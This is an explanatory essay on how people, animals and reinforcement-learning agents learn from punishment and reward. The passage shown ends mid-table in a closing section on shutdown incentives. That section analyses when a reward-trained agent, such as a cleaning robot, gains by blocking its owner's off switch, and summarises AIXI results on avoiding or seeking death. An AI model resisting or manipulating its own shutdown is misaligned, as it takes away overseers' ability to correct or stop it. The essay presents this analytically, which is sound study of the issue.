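Even if a shock followed the press at once, the error would still be +4.2, because pressing moves the rat from a bad condition to a less bad one. That improvement is enough to reinforce the press. The rat must still have some way to tell the two conditions apart, such as remembering that it has recently pressed, so the model still requires unseen cues.

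*Safety out of control* (Lloyd and Dayan, 2016), a review of how the brain handles threats, emphasizes this difference between "better" and "good". It also describes evidence that safety can act as a reward in its own right. Animals will learn a new action to turn on a light that has regularly accompanied the absence of shock.

### Why avoidance outlasts the danger

An animal that always avoids a shock can't find out that the shock has gone. The simulated rat would discover that nothing happens if it stayed still, but it does so on only about one trial in 45. When it does, the prediction error is about +0.2, because the rat saves the effort of pressing, and staying still becomes slightly more attractive. It would take roughly 1,300 trials, on average, before the rat pressed on only half of them. If the original shock had been −8 instead of −4, the final score for pressing would be 7.8, and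 the same decline would take about 60,000 trials. If pressing took no effort, there would be no decline.

An ordinary Q-learning agent has the same difficulty. Suppose it has learned that a short cut leads into a pit, with a reward of −4, and that the longer way round has a reward of −0.2. The designer then removes the pit. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate never enters the short cut again, so its estimate stays at −4. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need 29 visits to raise the estimate above −0.2. If it takes the short cut by chance once in 100 trials, that would take about 2,900 trials.

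Now suppose an action used to earn +4 but no longer earns anything, while another action earns 0.2. The agent also needs 29 visits to correct this estimate, but it makes one on every trial because the action still has the highest estimated reward. It therefore corrects estimates that are too high much faster than those that are too low. The agent weighs gains and losses equally, so this asymmetry comes entirely from which actions it tries.

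A table keeps its estimates of danger whether or not they are justified, but an agent that uses a neural network may lose even the justified ones. The network that Lipton and colleagues trained forgot dangers it no longer met.

Exposure therapy has patients face the feared situation again, but the old fear sometimes returns after it seems to have gone. According to *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety* (Yamamori and Robinson, 2023), the current explanation is that patients learn a second association, between the situation and safety, which competes with the original one. The simple update above can't reproduce the return of fear, because it overwrites the old estimate. In one experiment the paper describes, fear was less likely to return in people who tended to revise the original association than in those who tended to form a new one.

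People can also learn to avoid stimuli that have never preceded harm. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment by Augustson and Dougher in which volunteers learned to sort eight arbitrary symbols into two groups. The volunteers then saw one symbol from each group, and only the symbol from the first group was followed by shocks. When they could prevent shocks by pressing a button, they also pressed it for other symbols from the first group, which had never preceded a shock. A basic actor-critic model would not reproduce this behavior unless it already represented the symbols as similar.

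### Built-in responses to threat

Learning by trial and error is a poor defence against predators, because the first mistake may be fatal. The psychologist Robert Bolles argued in 1970 that animals start with a set of defences specific to their species, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting. An animal quickly learns an avoidance response that resembles one of these defences, but struggles to learn one that doesn't. This weakens any general claim about how fast punishment works, since the speed depends on which action the experimenter requires.

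A built-in response can even bring on the punishment. Lloyd and Dayan describe squirrel monkeys that reacted to shocks by pulling at the leash on their collar, which made the next shock come sooner. The monkeys apparently couldn't suppress the reaction. Similarly, *Disentangling the Roles of Approach, Activation and Valence* (Huys, Cools and colleagues, 2011) mentions pigeons that keep pecking at a light that predicts food, even if every peck makes them lose the food.

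Marc Guitart-Masip and colleagues designed a task in 2012 to measure such links in people. In *Motivational learning biases are differentially modulated by genetic determinants*, Richter, de Boer and colleagues (2021) gave a version of it to 281 people in three groups. On each trial, participants saw one of four abstract images and then a circle. They could press a button to show which side the circle was on, or do nothing. They had to learn the right response to each image from wins and losses of €0.50. Each image appeared in 60 trials. Chance affected the outcomes, so the right response didn't always lead to the better one.

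| What the participant has to learn | Effect of the built-in link |
|---|---|
| Press to win money | Helps |
| Press to avoid losing money | Hinders |
| Do nothing to win money | Hinders |
| Do nothing to avoid losing money | Helps |

People pressed more often for images that offered a win than for images that threatened a loss, whichever response was correct. If they had learned actions and outcomes independently, they would have learned all four conditions equally well. Richter and colleagues list more than a dozen studies with this pattern, so it is one of the better-replicated findings on human learning. The pattern shows up in averages, however, and most participants did gradually learn what each image required.

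Richter and colleagues compared six models, and the best was a Q-learning agent with one extra term. The model adds a constant π to the value of pressing once an image has brought a win, and subtracts π once an image has brought a loss. Suppose π is 0.5, and the agent has correctly learned that after one of the loss images pressing is worth −0.1 and doing nothing −0.4. Subtracting π lowers the value of pressing to −0.6, so the agent tends to do nothing and lose money. Psychologists call the term a Pavlovian bias because it doesn't depend on what pressing achieves.

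A standard reinforcement-learning agent has no such term. It would learn "press to avoid losing" as easily as "press to win" if the two were otherwise equivalent and its starting values suited both. We therefore can't infer from this bias in people and other animals that penalties make artificial agents passive.

In people, cues linked with losses can discourage or encourage action, depending on what the action is. Huys and colleagues asked 46 people to collect good mushrooms on a screen and leave or discard bad ones. In one part of the task, acting meant moving the cursor onto a mushroom. In the other, it meant throwing the mushroom away or releasing a button to avoid collecting it. While the participants chose, the background showed patterns they had learned to associate with gains or losses. Patterns linked with losses made people less likely to approach a mushroom but more likely to get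 rid of one. Patterns linked with gains had the opposite effects.

The response to punishment also depends on timing. Yamamori and Robinson report that an expected punishment tends to hold back action, while one that has already begun, such as a continuous unpleasant noise, promotes active escape. It makes sense to freeze while a predator hasn't noticed you and run once it attacks. They add that the bias is stronger in people with clinically significant anxiety, especially when an experimenter threatens them with shocks.

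The bias may be a reasonable compromise. An animal that retreats from anything associated with harm needs fewer painful experiences to learn, though it will sometimes retreat when it shouldn't. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (2025) tested this by giving a simulated agent a separate fear-learning system that favoured withdrawal. The agent explored more safely and learned nearly as efficiently as it did without the system. The influence of fear depended on how uncertain the outcomes were. The paper suggests that a fixed influence could help explain why some people with chronic pain keep avoiding movements after an injury has healed. MaxPain, the agent with separate values for reward and penalty, uses a similar division.

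### Signals of punishment in the brain

Dopamine is a chemical that some nerve cells release to influence others. Many dopamine neurons fire in a burst when an outcome is better than expected and fire below their normal rate when it is worse, so their activity matches a positive or negative prediction error. One of their main targets is the striatum, a region deep in the brain that helps select actions. On the usual account, bursts strengthen a "go" pathway there, making the last action more likely, and dips strengthen a "no-go" pathway, making it less likely.

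This account suggests that avoidance depends on the same signal as reward, and drug studies support it. Lloyd and Dayan review studies in which drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors kept animals from learning an avoidance response but left them able to learn that a signal predicts a shock. The drugs seem to impair the actor and spare the critic. However, the same drugs can make animals freeze more, so a rat may have learned to press a lever but be unable to do it.

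Recordings from animals in avoidance tasks also fit this account. In an experiment by Oleson and colleagues, a warning of an inescapable shock lowered dopamine release in part of the striatum. When the animals could prevent the shock, release rose on trials where they succeeded and fell on trials where they failed. *On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* (2013) explains this as a change in what the warning predicts. Early in training it predicts a shock, so dopamine falls and the animal freezes. Later it becomes the earliest sign of safety, so dopamine rises and encourages the animal to act.

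Other results are harder to reconcile with a single prediction error. Most studies find that shocks and puffs of air inhibit dopamine neurons. In one set of recordings, fewer than 15% of the neurons became more active in response to such events, but between 35% and 65% did so in response to signals that predicted them. Many of the responses to the signals may be mistakes, because the experimenters mixed these signals with similar ones for rewards. The results also depend on where researchers measure dopamine. A pinch of the tail raised dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens, the lower part of the striatum, for as long as the pinch lasted, but mostly lowered release in the surrounding shell. Later recordings in mice have led some researchers to deny that dopamine release tracks prediction errors in unpleasant situations at all.

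Lloyd and Dayan's solution is to split the prediction error into two parts. Suppose an animal that felt safe notices a predator. If it did nothing, its expected loss would be 4, but it has an 80% chance of escaping. Its situation is therefore worth 0.2 × (−4) = −0.8, which can be split into −4 for the danger and +3.2 for the prospect of safety. If dopamine carried only the second part, it would rise in response to a predator, even though the animal's situation had become worse. Some other signal would have to carry the −4, because an animal that learned from the +3.2 alone would seek out predators.

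Serotonin, another chemical messenger, is the leading candidate for that signal. Experiments have linked it to punishment and to holding back from action, and in several computational models it acts as dopamine's opponent. But Lloyd and Dayan, who favour the idea, admit that direct recordings from serotonin neurons have not supported it. Those neurons also seem to be involved in patience, satiety and movement, so calling serotonin "the punishment signal" is probably too simple.

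The lateral habenula, a small structure that can inhibit dopamine neurons, is another candidate. In zebrafish, active avoidance depends on a pathway from the habenula to the median raphe, one of the brain's sources of serotonin. The habenula therefore links the two proposed signals, dopamine and serotonin. But most recordings from serotonin neurons were made in another source, the dorsal raphe, so they don't test that pathway.

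There is evidence for some separation in people too. Unexpected pain and its unexpected absence produce prediction errors of opposite sign, so a single system could in principle learn from both. *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain* (2022) found that people use different systems for each. This division is between pain received and pain avoided, which isn't the same as a division between reward and punishment.

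The evidence as a whole suggests that animals learn to avoid punishment partly with the same machinery they use to learn from rewards, and partly with an additional signal of danger. Researchers disagree about what carries that signal and whether it is one signal or several.

### Learned helplessness

Separating danger from possible safety also implies that an animal has no reason to spend energy on defence when it cannot escape. In the predator example, the chance of safety would fall from 80% to zero, which would remove the +3.2 and leave only the −4.

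In the 1960s Steven Maier, Martin Seligman and colleagues gave dogs shocks they could not stop. When the researchers later put the dogs in a box where they could escape by jumping a barrier, many did not try. The researchers called this learned helplessness and concluded that the dogs had learned that their actions made no difference.

A standard agent can show something similar. Suppose an unavoidable shock gives a reward of −4 and each attempt to escape adds −0.2. The agent learns that trying to escape has a value of −4.2 and staying still has a value of −4. If the shock then becomes escapable but the agent treats the situation as the same one, it will keep staying still and discover the change only if it tries something at random. Lloyd and Dayan describe a more sophisticated version by Huys and Dayan, in which the animal carries over a general belief about how much control it has. An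 animal that expects little control also expects little benefit from exploring, so it never collects the evidence that would correct its belief.

Maier and Seligman reversed their original theory in 2016. They now argue that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged shock, driven by serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe, and that animals learn that they have control. When an animal detects control, part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, inhibits those neurons, and the animal stays active. On this view, the helpless dogs lacked the protection that the other dogs gained by learning they could stop the shocks.

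Experiments with pairs of animals help to separate the effects of shock from the effects of lacking control. One animal can end the shocks, while its partner receives the same shocks but cannot control them. Bland and colleagues found that serotonin rose in the striatum of the partners, compared with both the animals in control and others that got no shocks. This agrees with the revised theory. The evidence on dopamine is less consistent. Cabib and Puglisi-Allegra found signs that, after an hour of shocks, dopamine was higher in the animals with control and lower in their partners. Bland and colleagues found no significant difference.

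Dopamine seems able to change escape behaviour, whatever its normal role. Tye and colleagues modified dopamine neurons in rodents so that light could switch them on or off. Switching the neurons off reduced attempts to escape, and switching them on restored those attempts in animals that had gone through weeks of mild stress.

Control also changes how people respond to threats. *Sustaining Control and Agency Under Threat* (2026), a preprint, describes an online experiment with 457 people that varied the incentives, the effort and how much control participants had over the outcome. When people kept control under threat, they tended to persist instead of withdrawing. The people who performed best gave up more readily when they had little control. Giving up can therefore be the right response when control is low, but it becomes a problem when it carries over to situations where effort would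 work.

### Negative numbers and felt aversion

The simulated rat may press its lever for the same mathematical reason as a real rat, but this doesn't show that it dislikes anything. Its −4 makes some actions less likely. If episodes have a fixed length, the designer could add 4 to every reward, making a shock 0 and its absence +4, without changing the best policy. Yamamori and Robinson note that researchers who model fear sometimes write a shock as −1 and sometimes as +1 if the task contains no rewards. The minus sign is a convention chosen by whoever writes the model. Finding out whether a rat, a person or a program feels anything when it meets a penalty would take evidence about the learner itself.

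## Do people and animals learn faster from punishment or from reward?

Edward Thorndike, who studied how cats escape from boxes, at first thought reward and punishment were equally powerful. His law of effect (1911) held that satisfying consequences strengthen the link between a situation and an action, and that annoying consequences weaken it. In 1932 he withdrew the claim about annoying consequences. Psychologists argued about this for decades, and experiments on people still give conflicting results about whether reward or punishment teaches faster, largely because they measure different things.

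### The dispute over the law of effect

Thorndike changed his mind after experiments in which people guessed, for example, which of several English words matched a foreign one. He told them "right" or "wrong" after each guess. Hearing "right" made people much more likely to repeat a guess, but hearing "wrong" hardly reduced repetition. However, "right" carried more information. With five options, it identifies the answer, while "wrong" leaves four candidates. "Wrong" is also a very mild punishment.

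In 1938 B. F. Skinner reported an experiment with rats that had learned to press a lever for food. He stopped the food, and for a short time the lever also slapped some of the rats' paws when they pressed it. Those rats pressed less at first, but later caught up with the others. William Estes found much the same with electric shocks in 1944. Both concluded that punishment suppresses an action for a while without undoing what the animal has learned.

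Nathan Azrin and William Holz corrected this conclusion in a 1966 review. Strong punishment that immediately follows every instance of an action can suppress the action, sometimes completely, for as long as the punishment continues. Skinner's slaps were mild and soon stopped. The rats' recovery doesn't show that punishment is especially weak, because the effect of reward also fades after the reward stops, as when rats stop pressing a lever that no longer brings food.

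These experiments can't show whether punishment or reward works faster, because there is no natural way to match a shock with a food pellet. A stronger shock or a hungrier rat would change the result. Experiments on people can use wins and losses of the same amount of money.

### Learning rate and sensitivity

Even with equal amounts, a loss could affect a person more than a win in two ways. It could move the person's estimate further towards the latest outcome, or it could simply count for more. Researchers represent these with a learning rate α and a sensitivity ρ:

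V ← V + α(ρr − V)

Here V is the estimated value of an option and r is the outcome. Suppose two people start with an estimate of 0 and win 1 every time they choose an option. Anna has a low learning rate and a high sensitivity, and Ben has the reverse.

| Wins so far | Anna's estimate (α = 0.2, ρ = 2) | Ben's estimate (α = 0.4, ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1.34 | 0.92 |
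| 20 | 1.98 | 1.00 |

After one win, we can't tell the effect of the learning rate from that of the sensitivity. The learning rate sets how quickly the estimate approaches its final level, and the sensitivity sets that level.

Researchers also can't see the estimates, only the choices. The usual model gives the probability of choosing option A over option B as

1/(1 + e^(−β(V_A − V_B)))

where β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher estimate. If every outcome counted twice as much and β were half as large, β(V_A − V_B) would stay the same, and so would the choices.

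In *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors*, Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues (2026) added a sensitivity parameter to a model that already had learning rates and β, but their data couldn't determine its value. People also learned about rewards better in one condition than in another, and a formal comparison favoured a higher learning rate over more consistent choices as the explanation by only 55% to 45%.

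"Learning from punishment" is also ambiguous. Some studies compare losses with wins, while others compare outcomes that were worse than expected with outcomes that were better. An outcome can be better than expected even in an experiment that offers no rewards, such as when someone expects pain and feels none.

### Faster learning from good surprises

In a typical experiment with money, people repeatedly choose between two symbols that pay out with different probabilities. The researchers then fit a model with one learning rate, α⁺, for better-than-expected outcomes and another, α⁻, for worse-than-expected outcomes. *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning* (Palminteri and Lebreton, 2022) reviews such experiments and concludes that α⁺ is generally higher across settings and species.

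Whether people learn more from good or bad outcomes depends on whether they chose the option that produced them. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, compared learning from the outcome participants received with learning from the outcome of the option they had turned down. For the rejected option, people learn more from bad surprises than from good ones, as Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) explain in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*. People therefore seem to learn most from evidence that they chose well, whether their own option did well or the rejected one did badly.

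Some evidence of the bias comes from outside such tasks. *Neurocognitive biases from the lab to real life* (Vandendriessche and Palminteri, 2023) describes a study in which university students changed their expectations about grades more after good surprises than after bad ones. *Children are full of optimism, but those rose-tinted glasses are fading* (2022) attributes children's excessive optimism to weaker learning from bad outcomes.

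But a habit of repeating choices can look like a failure to learn from losses. If someone chooses a symbol again after a loss because he has chosen it often, a model without a habit term can fit that choice only with a low α⁻. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* (2021) reanalysed 20 people's choices from the experiments of Palminteri and colleagues. Without a habit term, α⁺ was significantly higher than α⁻ (p = 0.03). When the model included a habit that built up gradually over many choices, the difference almost vanished (p = 0.88). Some of the published asymmetry may therefore be habit, although one group of 20 is too small to show how much.

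The asymmetry can also reverse when people predict outcomes instead of choosing between options. In *Adaptive Prediction Error Coding in the Human Midbrain and Striatum* (2016), participants' learning rates were higher after worse-than-expected outcomes (p = 0.021). This may be because people predicting a number have no choice of their own to justify.

A bias towards good surprises sounds like a defect, but in simulations by Lefebvre and colleagues it helped agents earn more. To see how it could help, suppose an option pays 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Its estimated value settles where the average upward and downward corrections balance:

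pα⁺(1 − V) = (1 − p)α⁻V

This gives V = pα⁺/[pα⁺ + (1 − p)α⁻]. The table shows the result for two options, one rewarded 40% of the time and the other 10%.

| | Equal learning rates | α⁺ three times α⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Option that pays 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Option that pays 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Gap | 0.30 | 0.42 |

When good outcomes are rare, learning faster from good surprises than from bad ones makes a learner overrate both options, but it also widens the gap between the two estimates, so the better option is easier to pick. Learning faster from bad surprises has the same benefit when good outcomes are common. If the options gave rewards 90% and 60% of the time, learning three times as fast from bad surprises as from good ones would widen the gap from 0.30 to 0.42.

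*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports simulations in which a stronger bias towards good surprises correlated with better performance. The correlation was strongest when the two options paid out 40% and 10% of the time (r = 0.90), but it was still strong when they paid out 80% and 20% of the time (r = 0.70). In the second case, the bias narrows the gap between the options' learned values, from 0.60 to 0.49 in the example, so a wider gap can't be the only benefit.

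### Opposite results with pain and money

People trying to avoid pain seem to learn more from bad surprises. In *Different brain systems support learning from received and avoided pain*, 83 people made 144 choices between two options. Either could lead to painful heat on the leg, with a probability that drifted over time, and neither offered a reward. People switched options after 46.6% of painful outcomes and 5.4% of painless ones.

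In the placebo group, the learning rate was 0.72 for pain received and 0.32 for pain avoided. A person who put the chance of pain at 50% would raise that estimate to 86% after feeling pain but lower it only to 34% after avoiding pain. The researchers found a smaller difference, 0.62 against 0.44, when they reanalysed the choices of 23 people from an earlier experiment.

Another group took levodopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, and a third took naltrexone, which blocks the body's own opioids. In both groups, the learning rate for avoided pain was about as high as the rate for received pain. Their choices were also less consistent, with β at 5.3 and 5.7, compared with 8.8 for the placebo group. Neither drug changed how often people switched or how much pain they received. The higher learning rate and the lower consistency may have cancelled out. But a model can also fit similar choices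 with either a higher learning rate and a lower β or the reverse, so the drugs' effect on learning is less certain than their lack of effect on performance.

Huys and colleagues found almost the opposite with money. In the first part of their mushroom task, 46 people won or lost €0.20 for each response. After a loss, they repeated the response about half the time, no less often than chance. A model with separate sensitivities to wins and losses fitted their choices better than one with separate learning rates, and the average sensitivity to losses was indistinguishable from zero.

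The participants had noticed the losses, since they made almost no mistakes when choosing between images that predicted wins and losses of different sizes. Even a loss that counts as zero can discourage a response. Suppose the right response wins €0.20 on 70% of trials. Someone who counted losses as zero would come to expect 0.7 × €0.20 = €0.14, and each loss would then produce a prediction error of −€0.14.

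Huys and colleagues suggest that people rely on rewards because a reward shows what to do, while a punishment shows only what not to do. Rewards are therefore more informative when there are many options and few good ones, as in Thorndike's word experiments. With only two possible responses, wins and losses were equally informative, so the participants may have been following a rule that works better when good options are rare.

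Pain may not teach faster than losing money. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration*, used both in the same task and found no significant difference in how well people learned. They had first adjusted the pain and the monetary loss so that each matched a gain of 5 New Taiwan dollars, a small sum, so more severe pain might well have a different effect. The pain study also differed from most money studies in that its probabilities changed constantly, which makes it sensible to react quickly to bad outcomes.

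### When avoiding a loss counts as a gain

Like a rat that avoids a shock, a person who avoids a loss has to learn from receiving nothing. *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (2015) proposes that people judge each outcome against the average for the situation. If c is that average, the update for the chosen option becomes

V ← V + α(r − c − V)

Suppose one symbol in a pair has a 75% chance of bringing a win of 1 and the other has a 25% chance, and both otherwise bring nothing. A second pair has the same probabilities, but of a loss of 1. The average outcome across the two symbols is +0.5 for the first pair and −0.5 for the second.

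| Pair | Outcome | Amount | Amount minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Win | +1 | +0.5 |
| Wins | Nothing | 0 | −0.5 |
| Losses | Nothing | 0 | +0.5 |
| Losses | Loss | −1 | −0.5 |

Once the learner knows the averages, avoiding a loss is worth as much as winning, so the two pairs should be equally easy to learn. *The Computational Development of Reinforcement Learning during Adolescence* (2016) points out that without this adjustment, the best outcome in the second pair would be worth 0 and would reinforce the right choice less than a win does. The baseline in policy-gradient methods makes a similar adjustment for artificial agents.

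Carvalheiro and colleagues tested 102 people with these probabilities and amounts. When wins and losses came in separate blocks of trials, people learned equally well from both (p = 0.90).

Judging outcomes this way can mislead people when they compare options from different pairs. A symbol that loses on 25% of trials has an average outcome of −0.25, which is 0.25 above the average for its pair. A symbol that wins on 25% of trials averages +0.25, which is 0.25 below the average for its pair. Someone who relied on these relative values would prefer the losing symbol to the winning one. When the 2015 study tested how people valued the options after learning, context had a stronger influence if they had also seen the outcomes of the options they rejected. This makes sense, because seeing both outcomes gives a better estimate of the pair's average.

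People also differ in where they put the zero point between reward and punishment. Moustafa, Sheynin and Myers (2015), in *The Role of Informative and Ambiguous Feedback in Avoidance Behavior*, asked 200 students to sort images into two categories. For some images, a right answer earned 25 points and a wrong one brought no feedback. For others, a wrong answer lost 25 points and a right one brought no feedback. No feedback could therefore mean either a missed gain or an avoided loss. Students could also skip any trial, which removed the risk of losing points.

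Moustafa and colleagues fitted a model to estimate how much each student valued getting no feedback, from −1 (as bad as losing points) to +1 (as good as winning them). Students who skipped trials valued no feedback less than those who never skipped, and adjusted faster after worse-than-expected outcomes. A student who treats no feedback as a reward can still gain something from a trial that can only end in a loss or no feedback. Because the students who skipped trials differed in both ways, skipping alone can't show which difference is responsible.

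### What happens when rewards and punishments mix

Carvalheiro and colleagues also ran blocks in which one pair of symbols could bring wins and another could bring losses. In these blocks, people were better at seeking wins than at avoiding losses, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.52). They also learned about wins better than in blocks without losses (d = 0.38). Their learning about losses was slightly but not significantly worse (d = −0.18).

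One explanation is that losses lower the average against which people judge every outcome, so a win stands out more. Brain scans of another 26 people gave this some support, because responses to wins in the caudate, part of the striatum, were stronger when the block also contained losses. But the improvement in learning was not significant in this group (p = 0.081), perhaps because the group was small. I would expect the same pattern if people paid more attention to the pair with something to win.

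Lin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that punishment makes it harder to learn about rewards. In their task, options A and B could bring a reward when they appeared together, but B also appeared with option C in a pair that could bring only punishment. People chose correctly between A and B less often than in a comparison pair. Learning about punishment was no worse when the punishment pair shared an option with a reward pair.

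The findings probably differ because losses in Carvalheiro and colleagues' task came from other symbols, while in Lin and colleagues' task the same option had brought both rewards and punishments. A win may stand out more when losses come from other options, but an option is harder to judge if it has sometimes brought a punishment itself.

Performance fell in both experiments, although B was the worse choice for rewards in the first and the better choice in the second. If people had simply avoided B because of its punishments, their results would have improved in the first experiment. Instead, people more often chose the option that they seemed to value less. Lin and colleagues call this exploration, but it could equally be confusion.

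The effect grew with the stakes. It was not significant when people could win or lose 1 New Taiwan dollar, but it was significant at 5 and 25 dollars. In a final experiment with 72 people, the effect appeared again at 25 dollars in those who took a placebo, but not in those who took amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors.

Punishment can also have a lasting influence on choices after people have learned equally well about reward and punishment. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022) studied this with 192 people online in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*. Each of two actions could produce a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. Participants were told on some trials to seek gold, which earned them a point, and on others to avoid black, which lost them a point. The other color didn't matter on that trial. The screen showed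 the current values throughout.

People often kept avoiding actions that led to the black circle even when it was worth 0. They adapted to the current goal much more when seeking reward (an effect of 0.52) than when avoiding punishment (0.12). People adapted better to reward trials when these became more common, but they did not reduce their avoidance when punishment trials became rarer.

The same trials taught people about both circles, so this inflexibility is not a faster learning rate. It may be a low-effort way to stay safe. In simulations, an agent that always avoided the black circle but otherwise followed the instructions avoided as many punishments as a fully flexible agent. It earned fewer rewards because it turned down good actions that led to a harmless black circle.

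### Loss aversion

Many people would refuse a coin toss in which they could win or lose €10. This is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains when making a choice. Researchers measure it with a number, λ. For a person with λ = 2, a loss of €10 weighs as much as a gain of €20, so they would accept the toss only if the possible win were raised above €20.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss-aversion coefficient (λ) of about 1.96. Lin and colleagues' 27 participants had a similar average of 1.85.

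A person with a high λ doesn't necessarily learn faster from losses. In the coin toss, the amounts and odds are known, so there is nothing to learn. A person could weigh losses heavily when choosing but be slow to learn which option causes them. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, λ did not predict how much punishment disrupted learning about rewards (p = 0.85), although people with a higher λ chose apparently inferior options more often.

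Conversely, unequal learning rates can be mistaken for a dislike of risk. Suppose a sure option pays 0.5, and a risky one pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. If α⁻ is twice α⁺, the earlier formula gives the risky option an estimated value of 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 0.33. The learner will prefer the sure option, although both pay the same on average and the learner gives gains and losses equal weight. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* (2024) cites an experiment in which people whose learning rates differed in this way tended to avoid risk.

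### Anxiety and depression

Faster learning from punishment could help explain why anxious people avoid so much. Pike and Robinson (2022) combined 27 studies of learning in people with anxiety or depression and in healthy people. Because the studies had used different models, Pike and Robinson simulated choices from each study's results and fitted one common model to all of them. Patients had a higher learning rate for punishment, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, and a very slightly lower one for reward. A doctor could not learn much about any one patient from a difference this small. The average of the published results had suggested that patients made less consistent choices, but that difference disappeared under the common model.

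Larger studies of the general population point to sensitivity instead. In *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance*, Yamamori, Robinson and colleagues (2023) tested about 370 people online and then repeated the experiment with about 630 others. One option paid money more often but sometimes played a scream, while the other paid less often and never played it.

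People who felt more anxious during the task chose the safe option more often, even though it earned them less. In a model with separate learning rates and sensitivities for money and screams, greater sensitivity to screams relative to money accounted for the extra avoidance. Anxiety and safe choices were only weakly correlated in both groups, at about 0.075. People rated their anxiety after the task, so hearing more screams could also have made them more anxious.

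Different kinds of anxiety may have opposite effects on learning. Yamamori and Robinson describe a study in which people prone to worry learned more from threats, while people with physical symptoms such as sweating and muscle tension learned more from safety. Averaging the two groups could hide both effects. Sharp and colleagues found preliminary signs that worriers, but not people whose anxiety was mainly physical, were also worse at giving up an avoidance goal.

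### Which tasks favour reward, and which favour punishment?

People learn about equally well from wins and losses when the two are the same size, come in separate blocks and carry the same information. They learn better from rewards when wins and losses are mixed in one block, when only a few of many options are good, or when a good outcome confirms their own choice. They also learn better from rewards when the right response is to act. *Ultrasound neuromodulation reveals distinct roles of the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex* (2026) describes people learning quickly from rewards for acting and slowly from punishments for doing nothing.

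Learning from bad outcomes seems to be faster when they are painful, when the danger keeps changing and when there is nothing to win. The pain experiments had all three features, so we can't tell from them which one matters. Researchers could test this by giving the same people pain and monetary losses of matched severity, once with fixed probabilities and once with drifting ones. If people learned faster from bad surprises only when the probabilities drifted, the advantage would be due to the changing danger rather than the pain.

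## Why might a reward-trained agent avoid or seek its own shutdown?

A reward-trained agent can have a reason to prevent its own shutdown even if nobody gave it a goal of surviving. Shutdown is a termination, so the agent loses any positive return it would otherwise have received, just as it would from a penalty of the same size. If that return would have been negative, shutdown spares the agent the loss, which can give it a reason to seek shutdown.

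### When resistance pays

Suppose a cleaning robot gets +1 per step and γ = 0.99, so the return from running for ever is V = 100. Its owner is about to switch it off with probability q. The robot can prevent this, but doing so costs it k in lost reward, for instance because it stops cleaning to block the way to the switch. It expects (1 − q)V if it does nothing and V − k if it interferes, so interfering gives the higher return when

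qV > k

With q = 0.1, the robot gains by interfering if doing so loses it less than 10 in reward. If γ were 0.9, V would be 10 and the limit would fall to 1, so an agent that discounts the future heavily has less reason to resist. If interference only lowers the probability of shutdown from q to q′, the condition becomes (q − q′)V > k.

The same agent can avoid shutdown at one moment and seek it at another. Suppose a robot gets −1 per step, +10 for delivering a cup of coffee, and 0 after shutdown, without discounting. Twenty steps from the table, delivering the coffee would give a return of −20 + 10 = −10, so the robot would do better to switch itself off. Five steps from the table, the return would be +5, so shutting down would be worse. Once it has delivered the coffee and has no more reward to gain, shutting down doesn't reduce its return.

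An agent can learn about this loss only if its training includes shutdowns or if it can predict their effects. For example, the robot that learned to avoid human interventions had experienced them as terminations during training.

### Death as a reward of zero

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, 2016) studied the same effect in AIXI, an idealised agent that can learn any computable environment. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, gives simpler programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected return. No computer could run AIXI, and Martin and colleagues warn that real agents may behave differently.

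AIXI considers some programs that stop producing output, and no general method can identify them all in advance. AIXI's probabilities for its next observation can therefore add up to less than 1. If it gives one observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible observation 0.4, 0.1 is missing. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the probability that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions.

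"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" models an agent's chance of dying as the amount by which the probabilities of its possible next observations fall short of 1. The paper proves that death in this sense is equivalent to entering a state with a reward of 0 forever, because the missing probability adds nothing to the expected return, and neither do outcomes with a reward of 0. The agent therefore acts as if death were worth zero, although its design doesn't specify that value.

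The next two results apply to a version of the agent that already knows its true environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, the agent avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. For example, suppose staying alive brings a reward of 0.6 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Living is then worth 6 and dying is worth 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward makes living worth −4, but dying is still worth 0, so the agent switches from avoiding death to seeking it. Martin and colleagues call such an agent suicidal.

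The preference reverses only because the shift doesn't change the implicit reward of zero after death. If the designer included death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 there too, dying would be worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, and the agent would still choose to live. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could make an agent destroy itself once it became capable enough to be dangerous, but they accept that such an agent would itself be a safety risk.

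### Why survival looks safer over time

AIXI, which has to learn about its environment, becomes more confident of survival the longer it lives. Suppose it initially gives equal weight to two hypotheses that differ only in the risk of death at each step, which is 10% under one and zero under the other. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9.

| Steps survived | Probability of the dangerous hypothesis | Estimated risk of death at the next step |
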